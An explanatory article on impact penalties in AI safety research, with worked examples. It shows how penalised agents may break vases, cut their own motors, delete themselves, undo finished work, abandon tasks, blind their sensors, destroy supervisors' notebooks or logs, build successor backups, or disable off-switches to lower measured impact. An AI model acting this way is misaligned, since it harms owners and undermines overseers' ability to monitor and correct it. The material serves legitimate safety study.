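# Self-destruction and self-disabling by agents built to have little impact

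## Impact penalties and the ways an agent can disable itself

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world, or how much it could change it. Researchers in AI safety proposed such penalties to keep agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Under some of the proposals, the penalty is smallest when the agent can no longer affect anything, so an agent that maximises its reward after the penalty can gain by breaking things, crippling itself or ending its own operation. Such acts are *self-disabling*, meaning that they lower the agent's later ability to affect the world. The evidence for them comes from mathematical argument and from experiments in very small simulated worlds.

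### Rewards and side effects

Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a *reward*, a number it receives at each time step. The designer writes the function that produces the reward. At each step, the agent observes the *state*, a description of the current situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a *policy*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

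Training favours the policy with the largest expected total reward, but later rewards count for less. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used a default γ of 0.996, at which a reward twenty steps away keeps about 92 per cent of its value. At γ = 0.9 it would keep about 12 per cent. An agent that permanently cripples itself gets smaller penalties at all later steps, and those reductions count for more the closer γ is to 1.

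Reward functions usually describe a job and leave out nearly everything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example that the field has used ever since, in which a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. The list *test cases for impact regularisation methods* treats the vase as the case that any impact penalty has to get right.

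### The penalised objective

An impact penalty replaces the long list of fines with one general charge. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step in this form:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The *task reward* is the score for doing the job. The *baseline* is a state of the world against which the designer measures impact, and the *deviation* is a number for how far the actual state is from it. The factor β sets how heavily the deviation counts against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated its purpose with a vase and an omelette. Walking through the vase saves a robot a few steps, and a suitable β makes the penalty larger than that small gain. Breaking eggs is just as irreversible, but an omelette requires it, so the reward for the omelette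 should still exceed the penalty.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed an earlier version with the same structure and an extra precaution. It capped the task reward but not the penalty, so that a powerful AI could not earn enough reward to justify an enormous impact.

The penalty factor β is hard to choose. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The plant stands idle if β is high and runs once β is lower, but the AI may then choose a reaction with a little waste, most of it toxic, over one with more waste that is harmless. A designer might start with a very high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a fixed step can take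 the agent straight from idle to unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed factor with one that the system adjusts during operation, to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations.

Impact penalties commonly use one of three baselines. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with its earlier actions unchanged.

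Each baseline has a known drawback. The starting-state baseline penalizes an agent for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to stop natural processes and other people from changing things. The inaction baseline avoids this problem but can reward *offsetting*, in which the agent finishes its task and then undoes the result. Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. It also guarantees that the agent receives no penalty at any step where it does nothing.

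### Penalties on change and penalties on ability

The deviation in the formula can measure either what has happened to the world or what the agent is in a position to do. For the first, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of assorted quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the AI for shifting their probabilities. Amodei and colleagues argued for the second with the example of a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never spills any water, its designers would prefer that it had left the bucket outside. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test problems on small boards of squares, makes the same distinction between distance from an inaction baseline and potential for influence. In *Low-impact agency*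 (2023), Naiff and Goel called measures of the agent's own abilities "indexical" because they depend on which agent is doing the measuring.

A small example lets us count the difference. A robot moves among eight squares next to a vase, which is either whole or broken. The robot can travel from any square to any other and can break the vase but not mend it. It can also permanently disable its own motor, after which it can't move or touch anything. An outcome consists only of the robot's position and the vase's condition, so there are 8 × 2 = 16 outcomes.

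The motor's condition helps predict what the robot will be able to do, but it is not itself part of the count. A cut motor therefore affects the count only through the outcomes that the robot can no longer bring about. The designer chooses what to count, and such choices can change a penalty completely. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer describes the state and measures distance.

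Starting with a whole vase and a working motor, and given enough time, the robot can bring about the following:

| Event | Outcomes still within the robot's reach | Immediate change in position or vase |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits for one step | 16 | None |
| The robot breaks the vase | 8 | The vase is broken |
| The robot cuts its motor | 1 | None |
| The robot ends its own operation | 1 | None |
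| A person switches the robot off | 1, until someone switches it on again | None |

Suppose first that the designer penalizes the robot for actual change. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty, but cutting the motor and waiting do not, so the robot has no reason to cut its motor rather than wait. Under this kind of penalty, disabling itself benefits the robot only when staying in operation incurs a penalty. That can happen when the robot has already done its job, the room now differs from the baseline, and the penalty applies again at every remaining step. The robot can then avoid further penalties by disabling itself to end the episode.

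Now suppose the designer penalizes the robot one point per step for every outcome within its reach. A working robot loses 16 points per step. It can lower this penalty only by reducing the number of outcomes it can reach. Waiting does not do that, because an idle robot could still go anywhere and break the vase. Breaking the vase halves the penalty, and cutting the motor reduces it to one point. From the first step, before the robot has caused any damage, disabling itself therefore scores better than doing nothing.

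Whether the robot can lower its penalty by cutting a motor depends on whether the penalty applies to having abilities or to losing them. The designer in this example penalizes the abilities the robot has, as does a penalty on *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. A designer can instead penalize only the loss of abilities, or penalize gains and losses alike. Under either rule, cutting a motor increases the penalty if the baseline is a robot that still works.

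### Three ways to lose power

Destroying an object is the mildest form of self-disabling, because the agent gives up only its power over that object. In one sentence of their discussion of influence penalties, Amodei and colleagues noted that such a penalty might lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. A robot that did this would harm the vase's owner but keep its own motor and freedom of movement.

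An agent can also remove its own abilities, as when the robot cuts its motor. The agent still runs, observes the room, and receives rewards and penalties, and it may have other abilities that the designer did not count.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defined an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They proved that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always zero. They also showed that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks death, because zero is better than a loss at every step. Shifting the reward range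 from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to reverse the agent's behaviour.

Adding a constant to every reward ordinarily does not change what an agent does, but it can when the agent is able to stop. An impact penalty is subtracted from the reward, so if the penalty exceeds the task reward at every step that the agent can foresee, its best policy is to stop and avoid further penalties. A robot with a cut motor, by contrast, continues to incur any penalties that remain.

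These acts differ from a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues defined the no-op as having the same effect as the agent being off during that step. At the next step, the agent can act again with all its abilities intact. An agent that stays idle because β is too high has not disabled itself. A designer can put it to work by lowering β, but this would not repair a motor that an agent had disabled.

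When a person switches the agent off, the immediate physical result may look the same as when the agent ends its own operation, but the decision is different. The person can choose the moment, wait until the robot has put down what it is carrying, and switch it on again. Turner and colleagues require that an agent accept shutdown without having an incentive to shut itself down, which is one form of the *stop-button problem*. An agent that disables its off-switch also fails this requirement, because it protects its power to act instead of accepting shutdown.

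### What an inert agent leaves behind

An agent that works for an hour and then disables itself has still affected the world during that hour. The inaction baseline helps make such an agent look safe. Armstrong and Levinstein used as their baseline a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on, and assumed that such an AI has very low impact. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that never ran, but it doesn't account for what an agent does before it disables itself.

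Most obviously, a robot that cuts its motor at the first step can't do the task it was bought for. Where the penalty applies to the robot's abilities, the cautious remedy of raising β only gives the robot more reason to disable itself. If the robot breaks the vase instead, the penalty has caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

An agent that disables itself can also cause harm by leaving a task unfinished, however little it can do afterwards. Amodei and colleagues observed that a robot carrying a heavy box does not become passive by suddenly ceasing to act. Lindner and colleagues gave a more severe example, an AI driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. Naiff and Goel generalised the point to any task that requires a sequence of actions and cannot safely be stopped partway through.

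Processes that the agent has started continue after it disables itself. Lindner and colleagues discussed a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, wind may knock over a vase inside the house. The robot can prevent this by closing the door behind it, but not if it has shut itself down on the doorstep. A *successor*, another machine or program that the agent has built or started, also keeps working after the agent disables itself. Naiff and Goel noted that measures of an agent's own abilities do not include what a successor can do, so a penalty based on them can stay at its minimum while the successor has large effects on the world.

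## Penalising empowerment: breaking a vase to lose the option of breaking it

A designer who wants to penalize an agent's abilities must first measure them. Amodei and colleagues suggested empowerment, which other researchers had often used as a reward, and considered subtracting it from the agent's score. They warned in the same passage that the idea would not quite work as written.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can control its surroundings and sense that control. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains its appeal by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. An agent that maximises empowerment picks up keys and keeps away from walls. Penalising empowerment instead gives the agent a reason to leave keys on the floor and throw corkscrews away.

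### Control counted in bits

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as messages and the future state of the world as the place where they arrive. The more precisely an observer could work out the actions from the resulting state, the more control the agent has. *Mutual information* measures this in bits:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A stands for a sequence of actions and S for the state at the end of it. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment is the largest value that their difference, I(A; S), can take over all the ways of choosing the actions at random. Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel from actions to states.

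Taking the maximum helps the measure catch rare dangers. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, all but one of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses each action equally often, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is one bit, because mutual information is highest when the agent takes the odd action half the time. A penalty on capacity therefore counts a destructive action against the agent even if the agent would almost never take it.

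In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this maximum *potential* empowerment and distinguish it from *effective* empowerment, the control that an agent's actual behaviour exerts. They define effective empowerment as the mutual information between an instruction, which selects one of the agent's behaviours, and the future state. A penalty on effective empowerment would be a poor substitute, because a robot that behaves the same way under every instruction would incur no penalty, even if it smashes the vase every time.

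In a deterministic world, an agent that can bring about N outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ N. The actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and I(A; S) equals H(S). H(S) is largest when all N outcomes are equally likely, and it is then log₂ N. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

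The robot that shares eight squares with a vase can bring about 16 outcomes, so it has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. Breaking the vase leaves it with 8 outcomes and 3 bits, and cutting its motor leaves it with 1 outcome and 0 bits.

Each fragile object adds one bit to the robot's empowerment, however many others there are. In a room with ten vases, the robot could bring about 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 outcomes, which is 13 bits, and each vase it broke would lower the total by one bit. If breaking the first vase is worth the effort, so is breaking any other that takes no more effort.

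### When breaking the vase pays

Whether the robot actually breaks the vase depends on the task reward and on the penalty factor β. Suppose it earns 12 points per step for useful work over a run of 100 steps, and pays β points per step for each bit of empowerment. The vase stands well out of its way, so going over to break it costs 60 points of lost work. Cutting the motor ends the work. To keep the sums simple, let both acts take effect from the first step and let later points count in full. The robot's total is then:

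- 1,200 − 400β if it works and leaves the vase alone;
- 1,140 − 300β if it breaks the vase and then works;
- 0 if it cuts its motor.

The robot leaves the vase alone when β is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 3.8 it breaks the vase and carries on working, and above 3.8 it cuts its motor.

| β | Works, vase whole | Breaks the vase, then works | Cuts its motor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,120 | 1,080 | 0 | Leave the vase alone |
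| 1 | 800 | 840 | 0 | Break the vase |
| 5 | −800 | −360 | 0 | Cut the motor |

The penalty does not protect the vase anywhere in this range. When β is below 0.6, the vase survives only because it is too far away to be worth breaking, and a robot with no penalty would also leave it alone. If the vase stands in the robot's path, the robot breaks it at β = 0 and has even more reason to do so as β rises, until cutting its motor becomes the better option.

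Longer runs widen the range of β in which the robot breaks the vase. The lower boundary is the one-off loss from breaking the vase divided by the number of steps over which the saving lasts, here 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6. Over 1,000 steps it drops to 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.996, an endless run counts as 250 undiscounted steps, which puts the boundary at 0.24. The upper boundary hardly moves, since it can never exceed 12 ÷ 3 = 4. A robot in long service therefore breaks the vase at almost any β at which it still does its job.

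The penalty correctly discourages the robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, because doing so lets it decide whether the electronics end up wet or dry, which adds one bit of empowerment. But once the robot is in the room with the bucket, it can remove that bit either by carrying the water out again or by pouring it over the electronics and ruining them for good. The penalty afterwards is the same, so the robot will choose whichever takes less work.

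### Why an agent with no abilities scores best

Cutting the motor scores best at high β because it reduces capacity to zero, the lowest value possible. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state, as every action does for the inert robot. Salge and colleagues equate the loss of all empowerment with the agent's death, and they point out that an agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid dying. An agent that minimises empowerment has the opposite incentive.

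Changing the formula for ability doesn't help. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats the competing definitions of power as different ways to put a number on the same comparison, between the sets of outcomes that agents can bring about. Suppose a penalty depends only on the set of outcomes an agent can bring about, and never shrinks when that set grows. An agent that can change nothing has the smallest possible set, which contains a single outcome. If the penalty is the same for all such agents, as it is with empowerment, no agent can get a lower penalty than they do. Only the task reward then keeps the agent from disabling itself, and a large enough β will make the penalty outweigh any fixed task reward, as long as every useful way of behaving requires some ability that the penalty counts.

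Penalising empowerment is attractive because it counteracts a tendency to seek power that theorists have good reason to expect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates a result by Turner and colleagues with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down. The right-hand room gives it more power than the left-hand one, and shutting down gives it the least. Agents tend to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, because such states close off every other option, and only a very particular reward function makes one of them attractive. A task reward minus a heavily weighted penalty on empowerment is a reward function of that kind. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that agents may seek power from an inner drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, as well as to achieve some further goal. This strengthens the case for a penalty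 but doesn't establish how large it should be.

### A blackout that counts as one bit

Amodei and colleagues had two more objections, both of which arise because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much the results matter.

In the first objection, an agent can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Its only choice is whether to press, so the button adds at most one bit, the same as the vase. This makes the problem with the vase worse, because if nobody can restore the power afterwards, pressing the button uses up the option and the agent's empowerment falls by one bit. A robot with a reason to break the vase would have the same reason to cause the blackout, unless disconnecting the button took less effort.

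Ji and colleagues have since proved that, in worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent there can adapt to an unknown goal, provided that the possible goals favour no direction over another. They also showed that this guarantee fails with continuous states, or with goals that favour some directions. An agent can then have enormous empowerment that barely helps it reach its goals, yet it would still incur a heavy penalty on empowerment.

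The second objection concerns a person who stands nearby and writes down everything the agent does. Each sequence of actions then produces a different page of notes, so the agent's empowerment is at its maximum, although its effect on the world may be slight. If the robot has four possible actions per step and the measure looks ten steps ahead, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, and its empowerment is 20 bits if the notes count as part of the state. Without the notes it would have at most 4 bits. The robot could therefore avoid a penalty of 16 bits or more per step by destroying the notebook, which its supervisors might need. If an automatic log recorded the robot's commands instead of its movements, cutting the motor would not lower its empowerment, and the robot would have to destroy the log or stop issuing commands to reduce the penalty.

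An agent can also reduce its measured control and remain dangerous. Salge and colleagues define empowerment through the agent's sensors, so it covers only influence the agent can perceive. A robot that covers its camera and switches off its other sensors has 0 bits of empowerment, although it can still roll into the vase. Amodei and colleagues described a similar trick in another context, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. Measuring the true state of the world prevents this, but the robot could still damage its steering so that every command sends it to a random square. Its commands would then carry no information about where it ends up, so its control over its position would be zero even though it was still moving about the room.

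The designer must also decide how many steps ahead to measure empowerment. Suppose the eight squares are in a row and only the robot's position one step from now counts. From the middle it can reach three squares, including the one it is on, which gives about 1.6 bits. From the end it can reach two, which gives 1 bit, so a robot penalised for empowerment would gain by staying at the end. Over enough steps, the robot can reach every square from anywhere, and this gain disappears. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a case in which looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because the empowerment of one state keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this sensitivity to an arbitrary choice as one reason to measure impact another way.

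Looking further ahead also takes more computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An impact penalty requires recalculating empowerment at every step, and *Efficient Empowerment* describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to run while operating.

### Charging for only part of the outcome

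Amodei and colleagues still thought empowerment was worth pursuing, as an example of how a simple formula could capture a very general notion of influence, and they called for more precise variants. In a 2017 forum discussion of minimising empowerment, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind replied that the constraint should cover most but not all dimensions of the outcome. This is reasonable, because a robot has to control something to do its job, and a designer could exempt that part from the penalty.

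The running example has two dimensions, the robot's position and the vase's condition, and we can leave out either one.

| What the penalty counts | Robot works, vase whole | Vase broken | Motor cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and vase | 4 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Vase only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Position only | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

If the penalty counts only the vase, the robot can move about without penalty. It never has a reason to cut its motor, because breaking the vase brings the penalty to zero and lets it keep collecting reward. With the rewards used above, it breaks the vase once β exceeds 0.6, as before. If the penalty counts only position, the robot gains nothing by breaking the vase, but it cuts its motor when β exceeds 4. This penalty also doesn't protect a vase that stands in the robot's way.

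So the exemption changes what the robot destroys. It removes the incentive to break things only in the dimensions that the designer leaves out of the penalty, and the penalty no longer protects those dimensions. In a larger world, where the penalty still covered most dimensions, the robot would gain from breaking many more things.

Krakovna's word "constraint" could also mean a ceiling on empowerment instead of a penalty per bit. A robot within the ceiling gains nothing by losing more abilities. With a ceiling of 4 bits, our robot already complies and can leave the vase alone, though it is also free to break it. With a ceiling of 3 bits, the robot has to give up half of its outcomes to comply, which it can do by breaking the vase. A ceiling therefore avoids the problem if the designer sets it at or above what the robot can already do, and it then only stops the robot from acquiring more abilities.

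*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests another variant, minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment. This seems closer to what people care about, since a robot's freedom to roll back and forth harms nobody, but it does not protect the vase in the example. The destructive component there is the ability to break the vase, and the robot loses that ability by breaking it. The figures are the same as when the penalty counts only the vase. To protect the vase, the designer would have to penalise the damage itself as well as the power to do it.

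Krakovna and colleagues later considered penalising the agent when its empowerment falls below the baseline. If the baseline is a working robot beside a whole vase, cutting the motor carries a penalty of 4 bits and breaking the vase a penalty of 1, so the agent is discouraged from doing either. But empowerment is a total, and it can stay the same while its parts change. In their example, the agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. It might lose one reachable state and gain another, in which case it would not be penalised for sending the vase to be smashed. Their own measure, relative reachability, compares states one at a time to prevent such swaps.

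### Human power, competence and caps

No known design from 2025 or 2026 penalises an agent for its own empowerment. Researchers have also tried to manage the balance of power between people and machines by having the machine increase what people can do.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give a robot no task reward and have it raise the power of the humans around it. Their measure counts the goals that a person could attain, so someone who can choose among k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. An owner who can act only through the robot, and whose possible goals are the 16 outcomes, has 4 bits if the robot obeys and delays don't matter. Breaking the vase reduces this to 3 bits, and cutting the motor reduces it to 0. These are the same figures as before, but the robot now tries to raise them, so it has a reason to keep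 the vase and its motor intact.

The robot may still give up some of its own options under this objective. It models people as cautious, assuming they plan for the worst action it has not ruled out, so it can increase their power by promising to respond to certain commands in certain ways. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) developed the measure further and listed the behaviour they expected it to produce, including accepting correction, avoiding irreversible changes, and protecting the AI itself from harm and disempowerment. This self-protection is the opposite of self-disabling and brings risks if people want to switch the machine off.

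Penalising a language model's empowerment would partly penalise its competence. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which trains coding assistants to increase what their users can do, cites a finding that effective empowerment correlates highly with how well language models perform their tasks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a theoretical link. Under assumptions that include a particular model of imperfect rationality, the square root of an agent's empowerment is at most a fixed multiple of the reward it can expect, so an agent that does badly at its goals must have low empowerment. A model trained to keep its empowerment low could therefore comply by becoming useless, without any visible act of self-disabling such as cutting a motor.

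Limits imposed from outside, unlike penalties in the agent's objective, don't reward the agent for reducing its own abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses an agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in for the reward people want. In its model, a capable enough agent causes catastrophe, but one with sufficiently restricted capabilities can improve on the present level of performance. The agent works under this restriction but gains no points by tightening it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators set enforceable ceilings on measured agency, like emission standards, with a mandatory stop beyond them. Such a ceiling binds the developer, who could meet it by building a less capable system. If the developer instead trained the agent to score low on the regulator's metric, the metric would become a penalty on ability, and an agent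 that could do nothing would again have the best score.

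## Penalties that keep accruing: undoing the work or ending the run

A penalty on actual change gives an idle robot no reason to disable itself, but nearly every useful job leaves the world different from the baseline. If the designer penalises that difference again at every later step, the robot can avoid further penalties by undoing its work or ending the run.

### Comparing the world with one where the AI stayed off

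Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a single penalty for change, rather than one that accrues at each step. Their AI maximises task reward − β × R, where R measures how much the future differs from one in which the AI failed to turn on. The comparison only makes sense if the AI had some chance of staying off, so they suggested sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI can then estimate the probability of any event both with and without the signal arriving.

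Their simplest version of R uses the long list of assorted quantities that includes the air pressure in Dhaka. Each combination of values, w, is one way the world could turn out, and R is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any such w:

R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

Suppose a useful plan raises the probability of one outcome from 2 to 32 per cent and changes no other outcome's probability by more. R is then 0.3, and with a task reward of 10 the plan scores 10 − 0.3β. Leaving every probability unchanged scores 0, so the AI prefers the plan only while β is below about 33.

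Another version measures how hard it would be to detect, years later, that anyone had turned the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a low-impact AI to an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record and so almost certainly had little impact. They imagine an ideal observer who receives facts about some later period a few at a time and judges whether the AI was turned on. The more facts the observer needs before the evidence clearly favours one answer, the lower the AI's impact.

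Armstrong and Levinstein state that with a very large β "the AI will do nothing". They do not discuss an AI that deletes itself, but their definition implies that its penalty would also be close to the minimum. To reach R = 0 once turned on, the AI has to make the world unfold as if the gas had blocked the signal. In that world people find a machine that failed to start, and an AI that erases itself in its first moments leaves them with nearly the same thing.

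An idle AI also comes close to having no impact, but it draws power, and its owners may wonder why it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that news of an AI having done anything at all might influence later research and economic policy, in which case no value of β would be both safe and useful. An AI that was visibly idle could also make news. They proposed two precautions that narrow the gap between idling and deletion. The designer seals the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, and excludes quantities tied directly to the AI, such as its electricity use, from the impact measure. With both in place, the AI gains little by deleting itself instead of idling. It may gain more under the detection measure, because a running machine is evidence that someone turned it on.

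Because R compares whole futures, if the AI does damage and then deletes itself, the damage still makes the two futures differ and is still penalized. Deletion reduces the penalty only by preventing effects the AI would otherwise have had later.

Whether an inert AI's penalty is close to the minimum also depends on what would have happened in its place. Armstrong and Levinstein considered putting a stand-in, such as a chatbot, into the box to answer if the start signal fails. Silence would then differ from the baseline, so an AI that deleted itself before answering would incur a penalty. The AI would do best by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the chatbot.

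To get more out of the AI, its owners can exempt one sign of success from the comparison. In one example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the owners later announce whether that stock did best. Without the AI, a stock chosen at random would do best once in a thousand times. The AI only has to keep the world close to the one in which the random choice succeeded, so it can pick the best stock without being penalized for its owners' gains. Exempting the AI's entire message would be simpler, but Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the message could then be dangerous.

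They also described two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and considers only the impact it would have if the other AI were off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so neither AI expects to have any impact, although together they deflect the asteroid. This fails if the two can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it could see was false.

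### Driving impact towards zero

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about how hard a low-impact agent would try to limit its effects. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. The AI would push its other effects as close to zero as it could, and that effort might itself produce strange behaviour.

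Arbital's *Low impact* gives examples. Weather is chaotic, so almost any act changes it eventually. An AI that cannot avoid this might build a weather-control system to keep its later acts from changing the weather further. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on the course it would have taken without the AI. If the designer defined the penalty carelessly, the AI might get the lowest penalty by freezing all matter in the universe in place.

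An agent could also devote all its effort to unlikely possibilities. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed penalty written as a fraction whose denominator came very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. The penalty in those worlds would be enormous, so an agent that minimised it would do nothing except make those already improbable worlds even less likely. *Low impact* therefore recommends that the penalty in a world not grow faster than that world's probability shrinks.

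Any sensible measure would count taking over the weather as a vast change, and an AI that can do nothing may have no use for such schemes. They become a concern only if the measure is faulty or the AI can't match the baseline by doing nothing. The second condition is easy to meet, because a running machine always has some effect. Self-deletion is then the easiest of the extreme options, since it requires no new technology.

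A commenter on *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* suggested that killing all humans and then shutting down probably minimises change the most. That could be true if the designer measures change from the starting state, because people keep changing things. It is false under an inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because everyone would have gone on living.

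An agent can also bring its measured impact close to zero without becoming inert. *Low impact* describes two AIs with the same job, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that the job would get done without it, so each attributes almost no impact to itself, although the pair may have a large impact. An agent could create this situation on purpose by building a successor as its backup. Armstrong and Levinstein also noted that the AI calculates R with its own forecasting system, so it might lower R by altering that system, or the processing of its inputs, without changing anything outside itself.

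### Putting the vase back

Penalties in reinforcement learning usually apply at every step. One consequence is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a simulated world where a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and the episode always lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and leave it off.

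An inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke, so a whole vase on the floor can count as a deviation at every step until the episode ends. Suppose the penalty is 2 points per step and the agent removes the vase at step 3. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, it loses 2 points on each of 18 steps and keeps 14 of its 50 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after a total of four penalised steps, it loses 8 points and keeps 42. Lowering β narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it, because the agent already has its reward and loses nothing by moving the vase again.

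Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. Training took 10,000 episodes, and they repeated it with 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one whose agent did best on the designers' own score, which the agent never saw. Any offsetting in their results therefore occurred even with the best β they tried.

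They compared three measures of deviation. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. *Attainable utility* compares the highest scores the agent could get on a set of other goals from the current state with those it could get from the baseline. The discounted versions account for travel time, so a state that is still reachable but further away counts as partly lost. For the last two measures, the designer can count only losses, or count gains and losses equally.

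| Measure, with an inaction baseline | What the agent did after removing the vase |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Put it back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Put it back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses, either version | Put it back |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Left it off in some runs |
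| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Put it back |

Krakovna and colleagues thought the mixed result arose because the learning process failed to settle. The other results depend on whether the measure penalises a vase on the floor. Undiscounted measures that count only losses don't, because the agent could still return the vase to the belt and no state has become unreachable. The agent then has no penalty to offset. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while agents that consistently put the vase back scored 0.

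The same incentive could do far more harm outside a gridworld. *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they were, which would mean killing as many people as the cure saves.

### When ending the run pays

The agent on the conveyor belt could not end its episode early. An agent that can do so has another way to escape a recurring penalty. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 1 point for every step it operates, in a run of at most 20 steps. Once it stops, it receives no more rewards or penalties.

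| Steps the task takes | Stop at once | Finish, then stop | Finish, then stay on to step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| 15 | 0 | −5 | −10 |

An agent that finishes a task in n steps and then stops scores 10 − n. Stopping at once scores 0, so it is better when the task takes more than ten steps. Continuing to run after finishing only lowers the score. An agent that could not stop would do all three tasks, because it would end with −10 points if it finished and −20 if it idled. The penalty of 1 point per step changes the agent's behaviour only because the agent can avoid it by stopping.

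The agent can also abandon a task that it was right to start. Penalties already incurred make no difference, so it compares the 10 points with the number of steps left. If it is three steps into a nine-step job and is then delayed by five steps, it has eleven left and does better to stop, leaving the job unfinished.

The agent attempts only shorter tasks when success is uncertain. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the reward averages 6 points, and the limit falls from ten steps to six. Discounting has a similar effect because the penalties start at once and the reward comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a seven-step task is worth about 0.1 points and an eight-step task about −0.9, so the agent declines anything longer than seven steps.

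If the penalty starts only after the agent has changed something, as on the conveyor belt, the agent has no reason to stop before it has earned its reward, so it does the job first and then ends the run.

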